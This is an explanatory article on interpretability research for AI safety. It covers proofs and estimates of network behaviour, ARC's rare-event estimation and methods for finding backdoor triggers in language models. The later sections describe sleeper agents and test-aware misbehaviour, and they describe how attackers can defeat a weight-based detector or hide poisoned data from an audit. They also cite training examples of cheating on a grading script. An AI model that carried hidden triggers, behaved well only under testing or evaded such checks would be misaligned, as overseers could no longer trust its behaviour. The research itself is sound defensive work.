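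The same critic warned that a trained network may contain leftovers from training that serve no purpose, and would rather study how structure develops. Heimersheim agreed that no network is clean, but said nobody yet knows how much this matters. He told someone who preferred sparse transformers that listing the features active at a given moment may be easier than understanding whole circuits. He thinks such a list could give substantial confidence in a model's alignment if researchers had good reason to trust that it was complete. The experiments don't yet show how to check that. A high p may also have another cause, such as the model pulling unusual activations back towards familiar ones.

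### Where the names come from, and how far this scales

As with CLIP, naming what MAPS finds is not "data-free". People can read M because its rows and columns are words. If the tokens had only numbers, we could see that a head maps token 500 to token 900, but not that it maps countries to capitals. Elhelo and Geva supplied that meaning with their list. The names that Gentile and colleagues gave to directions get their meanings from the captioned pictures CLIP learned from, so "winter" means whatever people photographed and described that way.

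With these methods, researchers don't have to choose the right inputs beforehand. M covers every pair of tokens, including pairs that never occur together in any text. This helps most with claims about rare failures, where the main risk is that the data leave something out. To support a claim about every possible input, researchers would also have to follow the calculation through all the layers, which so far has worked only in tiny networks.

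| Question answered from the weights | Largest network tested |
|---|---|
| Which words does a head map to which? | Llama-3.1, 70 billion parameters |
| Which of two language models has someone poisoned? | 190 million parameters |
| Which game does this network play? | About 17,000 weights |
| What will this network output on a given input? | About 2,000 parameters |

The last result also needed ordinary code to do part of the calculation. Kabra and colleagues expect that beyond a few million parameters, a network's full weights will take up too much of a language model's context for this approach to be practical. They suggest compressing the weights first, but nobody has checked whether the signs of a backdoor would survive compression.

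## What can be said about inputs that nobody has run?

Algebra on the weights can sometimes show what a network does on inputs that nobody has run. For example, the bilinear neuron that outputs 2·x1·x2 stays between −1 and 1 on every input of length 1 or less. If x1 and x2 are drawn independently from a standard bell curve, its squared output averages exactly 4.

For whole networks, researchers pursue three aims. Some try to prove a claim for every input in a stated set. Others try to prove a claim about the average over a stated input distribution, which allows some bad inputs but limits how common they can be. Others estimate such an average from the network's structure. The estimate may be wrong, but for a large model it may be much easier to obtain than a proof.

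### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Running a network on every possible input proves how accurate it is without requiring any understanding of how it works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether such understanding makes the proof shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head, no MLP and, judging by its dimensions, about 8,300 parameters. There are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so the researchers could run them all. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of them.

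The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. It gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one lower. On the input 49, 49, 49, 50, the 50 therefore gets 3.4 / (3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention, slightly more than the three 49s combined.

Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into 102 different proof strategies. Each calculates a lower bound on the model's true accuracy from its weights, and the bound is valid whatever the weights are. Where the explanation doesn't cover part of the network, the calculation assumes that part does as much damage as possible. VPD's worst-case masks follow a similar idea, but VPD searches for the damage and may miss some, whereas a proof has to put an upper limit on all of it.

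| What the proof relies on | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Splitting the network into its separate paths | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.31% |
| More of the explanation | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof saves work by checking only inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). There are fewer than 64³ (about 262,000) such combinations, and the results on them limit what can go wrong on all other inputs. The shortest proofs depended heavily on careful bookkeeping. Dropping one refinement cut the guarantee from 70.2% to 34.9% with about the same amount of computation.

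These guarantees are proved averages that weight every input equally. A guarantee of 95.31% allows for about 787,000 wrong answers, though the transformers actually make about 13,000. It doesn't identify which inputs could fail, so only a guarantee of 100% would rule out an error on any particular input.

The method is also a fairly objective way to compare explanations, because a vague or mistaken one leads to a weak bound or a long proof. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used it to compare explanations of networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations and reflections of a shape. The paper's new explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier explanations did.

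*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applies the same standard to an MLP in a network that adds numbers the way a clock adds hours. Checking n inputs one at a time takes about n × d₁ × d₂ operations, where d₁ and d₂ are the layer's dimensions. The goal is about d₁ × d₂ + n. With 10,000 inputs and dimensions of 100, that would reduce 100 million operations to 20,000. The researchers found a way to analyze the layer by noticing that it approximately computes an integral.

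### Errors that pile up

Gross and colleagues consider noise the main obstacle to scaling up their proofs. Noise here is the part of a network's behavior that looks random even to someone who understands its algorithm. A proof can't rely on this noise averaging out, so it has to allow for the worst way the noise in one component could combine with the noise in the next.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* shows how this would work in a deeper model. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how researchers could in principle build a proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder whose features span several layers. The error bound passes from layer to layer:

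- error after layer l ≤ K_l × (error after layer l − 1) + new error at layer l

K_l is the largest factor by which layer l can magnify a difference between two sets of activations. If every layer can double a difference, an error of 0.001 could grow to about 1,000 after twenty layers, and the bound would be useless. The actual error would probably stay far smaller, because to grow that much it would have to arrive at every layer in the direction that layer magnifies most. At an MLP layer, new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron, so a crosscoder whose features interfered less would give a tighter bound.

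### Borrowing axioms from program analysis

Palumbo and colleagues took their definition of an explanation from abstract interpretation, a kind of static analysis that runs a program on descriptions of values, such as "x is 3, 5 or 7", instead of the values themselves. They use one function, α, to translate a network's activations into symbols that a person can read, so they can check whether the explanation arrives at the same symbols as the network. Another function, γ, translates symbols back into activations, so they can put the explanation's symbols into the network and check whether its output stays the same.

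Both checks also apply to sequences of steps, because errors can add up. If each step is wrong on 1% of inputs, a chain of 20 steps could be wrong on up to 20% of inputs, and a chain of 100 could be wrong on all of them.

The logic network the researchers explained has two transformer blocks. The first reads the formula as a list of clauses, and the second in effect tries the 32 possible assignments of true and false to five variables. There are about 10²⁰ ways to write ten such clauses, and the researchers tested 80,000 formulas. Abstract interpretation of software normally yields conclusions that hold for every input. The researchers adopted its definitions, but their conclusions lack that guarantee because their axioms are statements about probability that they checked on a sample.

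### Circuits with a certificate

Researchers can use a verifier to prove claims about infinitely many inputs. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a property, and tries to prove that every input in the region satisfies the property. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used one to find circuits in image networks. They connected the full network and a candidate circuit to the same input so that the verifier could prove a limit on the difference between their outputs. Starting with the whole network, they considered each part in turn and removed it only if the verifier proved that the score for the correct class would stay within a set tolerance.

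The region contained every image that differs from one of three chosen images by at most a small amount in each pixel. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues also built circuits the usual way, testing each removal on only the three images, and then used the verifier to check these circuits over the same region.

| Images | Parts in the network | Parts kept, by testing | Parts kept, by proof | Tested circuits that held over the region | Time per proved circuit |
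|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Airport runways | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits held over the region. They were only slightly larger than the tested ones, so a small increase in size was often enough to fix the failures of ordinary circuits. Hadad and colleagues also checked whether circuits still held when the activations outside them could take any values that inputs in a region could produce. Circuits found by mean ablation passed this test in 33 to 63% of cases, depending on the dataset, so the choice of replacement value matters even for very small networks.

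The digit network has 10,479 parameters. The traffic-sign network is the largest, with about 273,000 according to its published dimensions. Verifying larger networks takes much more computation, and even at these sizes 1 to 5% of the checks on the tested circuits timed out.

The regions are also tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the region around one digit contains about 10^−1332 of all possible images. The images outside it are mostly static, but they include nearly every digit anyone will ever write. When Hadad and colleagues made the region five times wider in each pixel, the proved circuits grew to 28.75 of the 31 neurons on average, so they hardly simplified the network. A certificate also shows only that the circuit and the network agree, and both might misread the same image.

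### Estimating a risk without an example of it

Nobody can currently prove anything comparable about a large language model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to produce good estimates instead.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical AI engineering assistant that must never suggest anything catastrophic. A red team searches for inputs that would make it do so and finds none. ARC suggests treating the red team as a process that generates inputs, and estimating the probability that it generates a catastrophic one. If that probability is one in a trillion, the red team will almost certainly never find such an input, but a user who searches harder might.

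Suppose a detector C outputs 1 if the action of a model M is catastrophic and 0 if not. The aim is to estimate E[C(M(x))], the probability of a catastrophic action on an input x drawn from a distribution D. ARC argues that even a rough estimate can be useful. A model that deliberately causes harm when it thinks nobody is testing it will sometimes misjudge whether it is being tested, so its probability of catastrophe should be far higher than that of a model that could only cause one by accident.

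### Where importance sampling won

*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) first comparison of ways to estimate the probability of rare events, using small language models with one, two or four layers. The rare event was the model choosing a particular next token, with a true probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use about as much computation as 65,536 runs of the model. With that budget, ordinary sampling has less than a 1% chance of seeing an event with probability 10⁻⁷ even once.

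Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, q, that makes the event more common, and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of input x, the estimate is the average over inputs drawn from q of

- p(x) / q(x) if the event happens, and 0 if it doesn't

Suppose the event happens exactly when the last token is "zebra", which has a probability of one in a million. If we draw "zebra" half of the time instead, we weight each success by 0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002. About half of the draws are successes, so the average is about 0.000001, and a hundred draws are enough for a good estimate.

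The researchers tried two ways of choosing q. One used gradients to adjust each token's probabilities separately, and did better on the smaller models. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, towards those that gave the target token a high score. It did better on the larger models, probably because their outputs depend more on combinations of tokens.

They compared these with activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's activations and uses it to estimate the probability of the rare event. The better version divides each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 recorded activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

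Both versions of importance sampling beat both versions of activation extrapolation, and the bell curve was barely better than always giving the same answer. So in this experiment, searching for inputs that trigger the event worked better than modelling what happens inside the network.

To estimate an output's probability, importance sampling needs to find at least one input that produces it. ARC's counterexample is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that gives a chosen hash, but if we treat the hashes as random, we can estimate that hash's probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶ without finding one.

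The experiment was also far from realistic. The tokens in each input were independent of each other, so even the "English" inputs were strings of unrelated words. Each event was a single token, which a developer could block, whereas a dangerous plan would take many tokens.

### Never assume that the unseen resembles the seen

After this comparison, the team moved to simpler networks with random weights, according to *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the project. It also adopted a stricter standard, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) sets out in *Competing with sampling*. Estimates should be mechanistic, meaning that they deduce a network's average output from its structure. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles what has been observed.

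Suppose a network takes n bits as input, and a simple analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. Someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling estimate of the average would be 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs gave 1 and nothing in the known structure connects those 100 to the rest. For n = 30, that is about 0.00000009.

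This rule looks absurd if the network really does always output 1. ARC replies that the weights must then contain a reason for it, and a short explanation of that reason would allow the estimator to answer 1. The benefit of the rule is clearer for a model that might behave well only during tests, because under the rule a hundred good answers are evidence about only those hundred inputs.

In ARC's main illustration, a catastrophe requires three conditions to hold at once. Each holds on one input in a million, and an analysis of the model has shown that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then (10⁻⁶)³, or 10⁻¹⁸. Detecting a catastrophe by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three conditions' probabilities separately.

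The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Unlike a proof, an estimate doesn't have to rule this out, so it could be dangerously low. The illustration also doesn't fully follow the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) own rule, since it samples each condition. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from June 2026, extends the rule to every component of a model and to anything calculated from it. By that standard, activation extrapolation isn't mechanistic either.

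In the June post, which gives a personal view, ARC's Mike Winer uses an example from number theory. Each whole number gets the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value up to 2³⁰. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and their values add up to 40. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. If we instead presume that the values average 0 and are unrelated to each other, the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The second estimate is much better, because the true average is very close to 0. Winer noted that mathematicians had proved only the presumption that the values average 0, and that the presumption that they are unrelated would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

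### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. In the version that ARC stands behind, a network with parameters θ takes two inputs, a context c and an ordinary input x. For every architecture there should be an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π no longer than a constant multiple of θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

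- G runs in time O(1/ε²) × (the time for one run of the network)
- the average over c of (G − E_x[M(c, x)])² is at most ε² × the average over c of Var_x[M(c, x)]
- G is mechanistic

The first two conditions describe what someone would get by running the network on 1/ε² random inputs. With ε = 0.01, that means 10,000 runs. If the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability, its variance is 0.25, and the typical error is √(0.0001 × 0.25), or 0.005.

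The context c prevents G from simply copying its answer from the explanation π. Without c, π could just state the network's average output. If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ averages, far more than π can list, so π has to contain information from which G can work out the average for a given c.

G may still run the network on some inputs. Suppose a network takes 100 input bits, but only the first ten affect its output. Of their 1,024 combinations, 502 happen to give 1, so the network outputs 1 slightly less than half of the time. The explanation should include the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant. G can then check the 1,024 combinations itself. If it only has time for 512, it assumes that the rest are split evenly.

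An estimator that only matches sampling would do little for safety. For an event with probability one in a million and a budget of 10,000 runs, the second condition allows a typical error of 0.00001. This is ten times the probability itself, so an estimator that always returned zero would meet the condition. ARC hopes that an estimator which never does worse than sampling will do much better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained networks, but the principle doesn't imply this.

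Knowing that an explanation exists is also of little use if nobody can find it. In a second version of the conjecture, an explaining algorithm builds up π as it follows training from start to finish, using at most a constant multiple of the computation that training uses. If it used the same amount, a safe model would take twice the computation, which ARC considers a small increase. Unlike most interpretability researchers, ARC doesn't need people to understand the result. An explanation could be as long and unreadable as the network, provided an algorithm can use it.

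### Carrying a distribution through a network

ARC's best-developed estimator, cumulant propagation, starts from a description of the input distribution and works out, layer by layer, how the activations are distributed.

Suppose the two inputs to the neuron with weights 2 and −1 come independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their weighted sum is then normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 2² + (−1)² = 5. The neuron replaces negative sums with zero, so by a standard formula its output has mean √5 / √(2π), or about 0.89, and variance about 1.70.

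The next layer is harder, because the outputs no longer follow a bell curve and different neurons' outputs are related. Suppose the layer contains a second copy of the same neuron, and a later neuron subtracts one output from the other. The difference is always 0. If we tracked only means and variances, we would treat the two outputs as independent, calculate a variance of 3.4 for their difference, and estimate the later neuron's average output at about 0.74.

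Cumulants are numbers that summarise such relationships. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The method goes as follows:

1. Choose the highest order K to track, and write down the cumulants of the inputs.
2. At each matrix of weights, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones. This step adds no error of its own.
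3. At each activation function, approximate the function by a series of polynomials and use the first terms to estimate the new cumulants.
4. At the output, report the first-order cumulant as the estimated average.

A higher K gives more accuracy in a wide network but requires much more computation. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 second-order cumulants, about 17 million third-order cumulants and over four billion fourth-order cumulants, though many are duplicates.

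### Results on wide random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) proves that the method can estimate a network's average output in fewer operations than sampling. The result applies to MLPs with random weights, a fixed number of layers, n neurons in each layer and Gaussian inputs. For a mean squared error of about ε², sampling needs on the order of n²/ε² operations, while the paper's best algorithm needs on the order of n/ε², provided that ε² is no larger than about 1/n². The theorem covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mostly used ReLU.

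This required treating the cumulants of a single neuron differently from those that connect two neurons. Covariances between different neurons shrink as a network gets wider, so rough approximations of them add little error, but the variance of a single neuron does not shrink. Without this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling as the width increased.

ARC tested the algorithms on networks with 256 neurons per layer and got the true averages from about 17 billion samples. For the same number of operations, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, the algorithms did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. The advantage should return at any fixed depth if the network is wide enough, but nobody knows whether it survives when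 depth grows along with width. The algorithms also often take longer to run than sampling, because ARC hasn't optimised the code.

For safety, the results on rare events matter more. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with one that outputs 1 only above a threshold of 3, and estimated how often it outputs 1. With about the same computation, sampling could use 5,695 inputs, so we can learn little from it about events rarer than one in 5,695. Their algorithm had a relative error below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, or about one in 570,000. It remained the best of the methods they compared until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

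How much this result matters depends on whether the method can work beyond random networks. Random weights are the easy case, because each neuron adds up many unrelated contributions, and such sums roughly follow a bell curve. Training selects weights for what they do together, so the contributions in a trained network may no longer be unrelated. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, with the much harder step from each stage of training to the next not yet done.

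Since the estimates change smoothly with the weights, developers could in principle train a model to reduce an estimated risk without any examples of it. Ordinary training can't respond to a disaster that never appears in its samples. In a first trial, Wu and colleagues used only the estimates to train a small network with eight neurons per layer to imitate a random one with 16. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

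### Learning the data, but not the model

We can't write a formula for the distribution of real requests to a chatbot, as we can for a bell curve. Researchers have to look at the requests to learn how many people ask for homework help and how many for relationship advice, because they can't work this out from the model's weights.

ARC would let researchers learn the input distribution from samples, but not infer the model's behaviour from them. ARC argues that training has optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nobody has optimised the world's parameters that way.

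Suppose a model fails whenever a number x exceeds 4, and we know that x follows a bell curve with variance 1 but don't know its mean. If the true mean is 0, failures happen about three times in 100,000, so a test on 1,000 real inputs has a 97% chance of producing none. But the same 1,000 inputs let us estimate the mean to within about 0.03. If we then calculate the failure rate from that estimate, the bell curve and the model's rule, the result is typically within about 13% of the true rate.

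The division works very well here because we knew the shape of the distribution. If one real input in 1,000 came from a separate group in which x is always above 4, the failure rate would be more than 30 times higher than the bell curve implies, and there would be a 37% chance that our sample contained no inputs from that group. We would badly underestimate the risk despite understanding the model perfectly, because we assumed that the inputs we hadn't seen resembled the ones we had.

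ARC accepts that researchers would need a prior, an assumption about what kinds of distribution are plausible. Winer suggests, for instance, a bell curve with an unknown mean, or the output of a generative model with unknown parameters. He says ARC has spent very little time on such problems, though he now regards them as well-defined questions that someone could work on.

The justification is weaker for some inputs. People optimise jailbreaks to make the model fail, and a developer can plant a hidden trigger for the same purpose. A model that works as an agent also influences what it reads next, through the files it writes and the people it talks to. In these cases, it is hard to separate assumptions about the inputs, which we are willing to trust, from assumptions about the model, which we are not. It would help to use a distribution broad enough to include such inputs, but the estimate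 would then depend on how much probability someone chose to give them.

### What ARC has not solved

The largest gap is in handling trained networks. In a random network, low-order cumulants contain most of what matters. Training can make a few high-order cumulants important, and there are far too many of these to track them all. ARC wants to use an explanation, built up during training, to identify which ones to track. One idea is to treat the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, then apply the methods for random networks. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress, but not a complete solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer where only the last layer of weights is trained.

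Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of identifying structure in the weights and passing it to an estimator, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

ARC also has no worked-out method for mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag inputs on which a model does well for the wrong reasons, such as by tampering with the test. Winer can't say how it would work and doubts that any of his colleagues can. ARC has mostly set it aside, though some of his colleagues remain optimistic. What to estimate is also an open question. A low estimated probability of catastrophe is only as reliable as the detector used to identify catastrophes, and a model cleverer than the detector could fool it.

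Cryptography gives another reason to doubt that weights alone will be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a programmer can scramble a program so that its code reveals nothing more than running it would. If weights could hide a mechanism equally well, no feasible analysis of the finished network would find it. ARC therefore plans to watch all of training and record each structure as it forms. A developer could do this with its own models, but an outside auditor who received only the finished weights could not.

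In August 2026, ARC's new executive director described the programme in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first is that every regularity in what a computation does has a good explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour isn't much harder than training the network, which the director thinks is less likely than not. At present, nobody can predict how often GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, will solve randomly generated maths problems without running it and counting. The director puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI surpasses its researchers at about 10%. Those goals include separating what a model has learned about the world from the way it computes. If the programme is going to fail, the director thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

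## What if the dangerous behaviour never appears in the data?

The main safety argument against explaining a model from its traces is that a dangerous behaviour may occur only on inputs outside the dataset, so the traces would contain no example of it. ARC tries to deduce risks from the model's structure for this reason.

Suppose a coding assistant writes safe code unless the prompt contains a certain phrase. A few neurons recognise the phrase and make the model write code with a security hole. They output zero on all other text. Setting the weights that lead out of those neurons to zero produces a second model, which is harmless. On any text without the phrase, the two models have the same activations. A researcher who has only traces from such text must reach the same verdict on both models, and so will be wrong about one of them.

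Security researchers call a hidden behaviour like this a backdoor, and the input that sets it off a trigger. A backdoor can arise without anyone planting it. For example, a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would misbehave only on inputs that no test contains.

Training that installs a backdoor usually also changes the model slightly on other inputs, so how much the argument matters in practice depends on how much of the hidden behaviour shows up in ordinary traces.

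### A list of every feature

Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes how interpretability might one day support the claim that a model never deliberately deceives people. Researchers would list all of the model's features, so that they could make claims about every one. A model that understands people needs some way to represent deception, so it would not be enough to check the list for a "deception" feature. The claim would have to be about circuits, for example that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits. A complete list would also help with dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

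A sparse autoencoder could supply such a list, but it can miss features that its training text lacks. In the coding assistant example, the autoencoder would reproduce every recorded activation just as well without a feature for the phrase, so its reconstruction error would not reveal the omission.

Autoencoders are much more useful to researchers who already know the trigger. In 2024, Anthropic isolated the features behind "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, but the method needed the datasets used to train those models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines language models that switch from English to another language after certain trigger words. Some autoencoder features detected the trigger but couldn't be used to control the switch, while others could be used to suppress it.

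Even a trace that contains the trigger can mislead someone looking for the wrong sign. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model in which a nine-token Latin phrase makes the output switch to French. Language probes still classified the activations as English throughout the middle and late layers.

### Planted triggers in an image classifier

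Researchers can test interpretability tools by planting a backdoor in a model and checking whether the tools help people find it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 backdoors in an image classifier. Some triggers were small patches, such as a smiley that made the classifier answer "bullfrog". Others were visual styles, such as wood grain, or everyday objects. For instance, a fork anywhere in a photograph could make the classifier answer "cicada".

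The first test covered 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the model's answer. Most did not clearly outperform a simple edge detector, even though they received images containing the trigger, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

Nine other methods needed no such images. They constructed pictures that push the classifier towards a chosen answer, in the hope that the pictures would resemble the trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at the pictures and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Even with the best methods, people picked correctly less than half of the time, and no method worked for the visual styles.

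Casper and colleagues point out that planting a trigger tends to create a very strong association, so real faults may be harder to find. The test was also easier because the classifier has only 1,000 possible answers, which an auditor could investigate one by one, but nobody has a list of everything a language model might do wrong.

### Finding a language model's trigger

An auditor may be able to guess the bad behaviour without knowing what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues, in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt touched on a certain subject, such as fruit. They then looked for changes to the activations that would produce the reply on harmless prompts, and compared these changes with autoencoder features. This revealed the trigger in all three toy models. For one of them, the researcher doing the search started out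 knowing only the reply.

The method failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The search found changes that made the model warn people about bananas, but none that were recognisably about peanuts. The toy task was also easier than Qin and colleagues wanted, because each fixed reply was related to its trigger.

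Microsoft researchers built a scanner that needs to know neither the trigger nor the behaviour. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that installed the backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe the steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. The model often writes out its poisoned training examples, trigger included.
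2. Collect the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each string in front of ordinary prompts and look for signs of a trigger. The prompt's tokens pay it little attention, the model's output becomes more predictable, and the output differs greatly from the usual one.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time.

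*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to AI News, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. A larger worry is that a harmful behaviour might arise without any poisoned examples for the model to memorise.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

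Khilar recovered triggers without running the suspect model. The auditor needs the original model that the suspect was fine-tuned from, and about five harmless fine-tunes of the same original. Subtracting the original's weights from the suspect's shows what fine-tuning changed. For each token in the vocabulary, Khilar measured how strongly this change acts on the activations the token produces in the original model.

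These raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions whatever the task. Even two unrelated harmless fine-tunes gave scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its usual value:

- z_t = (s_t − μ_t) / σ_t

Here s_t is the score of token t in the suspect model, and μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of its scores in the harmless fine-tunes. Excluding punctuation and short fragments, the token with the highest z_t is the best guess at part of the trigger. The phrase "Quartz ledger:" made one model agree with any wrong answer the user suggested, and the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It found a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, and Khilar had finalized the method before creating these triggers.

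So the weights can reveal a trigger that no dataset contains, but an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar trained backdoored models with a penalty on this score, the method failed on all eight, and the backdoors worked as well as before. The changes it detects also aren't what makes the backdoor work, since the trigger still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the weights the method reads to their original values. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Inspection also has theoretical limits. For some kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a behaviour from every feasible inspection.

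### Inspecting the training data instead

An auditor who searches the training data for a backdoor can miss it, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were lists of numbers, so the data contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these examples, never answered ordinary questions in German.

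Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 more number lists to the training data. The model had written these without the German instruction, in response to prompts with other names or no name. The newly trained model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Extra training on the original 5,000 examples did not have this effect.

The explanation resembles the toy network whose two inputs are always equal. In the poisoned examples, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the data don't show which of them goes with German. Training tends to choose the task, which makes up much more of the prompt than the name does, and ordinary questions don't contain the task. The clean examples contain the task without the influence of the German instruction, so training attributes German to the name instead. Clarke and colleagues describe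 this with a simple regression model:

- L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

L is the share of the behaviour that appears when an ordinary question includes the trigger. n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to tie the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

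A similar effect occurred with examples of cheating on tasks, each preceded by an instruction to do whatever passes the grading script. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when given that instruction. When four fifths of the examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. These experiments used small models and data built for the purpose. Another model also learned the German backdoor without any clean examples when there were enough poisoned ones. Still, an auditor could read a suspicious batch of data, train a model on it, find nothing, and approve it, even though it creates a backdoor once a developer mixes it with the rest of the training data.

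### What unrelated text can reveal

In the example of the coding assistant, the hidden mechanism has no effect on ordinary text. Models that researchers have trained on one narrow subject are often very different. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 33 such models and their originals on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

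- δ_j = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before), at token j

They translated these differences into words by inserting them into the model's activations and recording which tokens it then predicted. They also added the differences to the activations while the model answered ordinary questions. One model had picked up a love of cats from training only on lists of numbers. Its differences, measured on unrelated text, gave tokens such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when the researchers amplified the differences, a joke about a barista and a physicist turned into one about "cozy cat coffee".

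Minder and colleagues then had an AI agent work out what each model had been trained on. A grader scored its answers from 1 to 5. A score of 2 generally meant that the agent had found the broad subject, and higher scores required details.

| Agent's information | Prompts it could send | Models with a score of 2 or more | Models with a score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
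| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary conversation only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

This is strong evidence that researchers don't always need the right data, but overfitting probably causes the effect. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always giving baking-related words a higher probability. When Minder and colleagues undid the shift along δ, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested and improved on ordinary web text in two of them.

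Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. Adding one part unrelated text to ten parts narrow data weakened the traces substantially, and with equal parts of each, the agents no longer scored above 2 on average. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistically easy to interpret.

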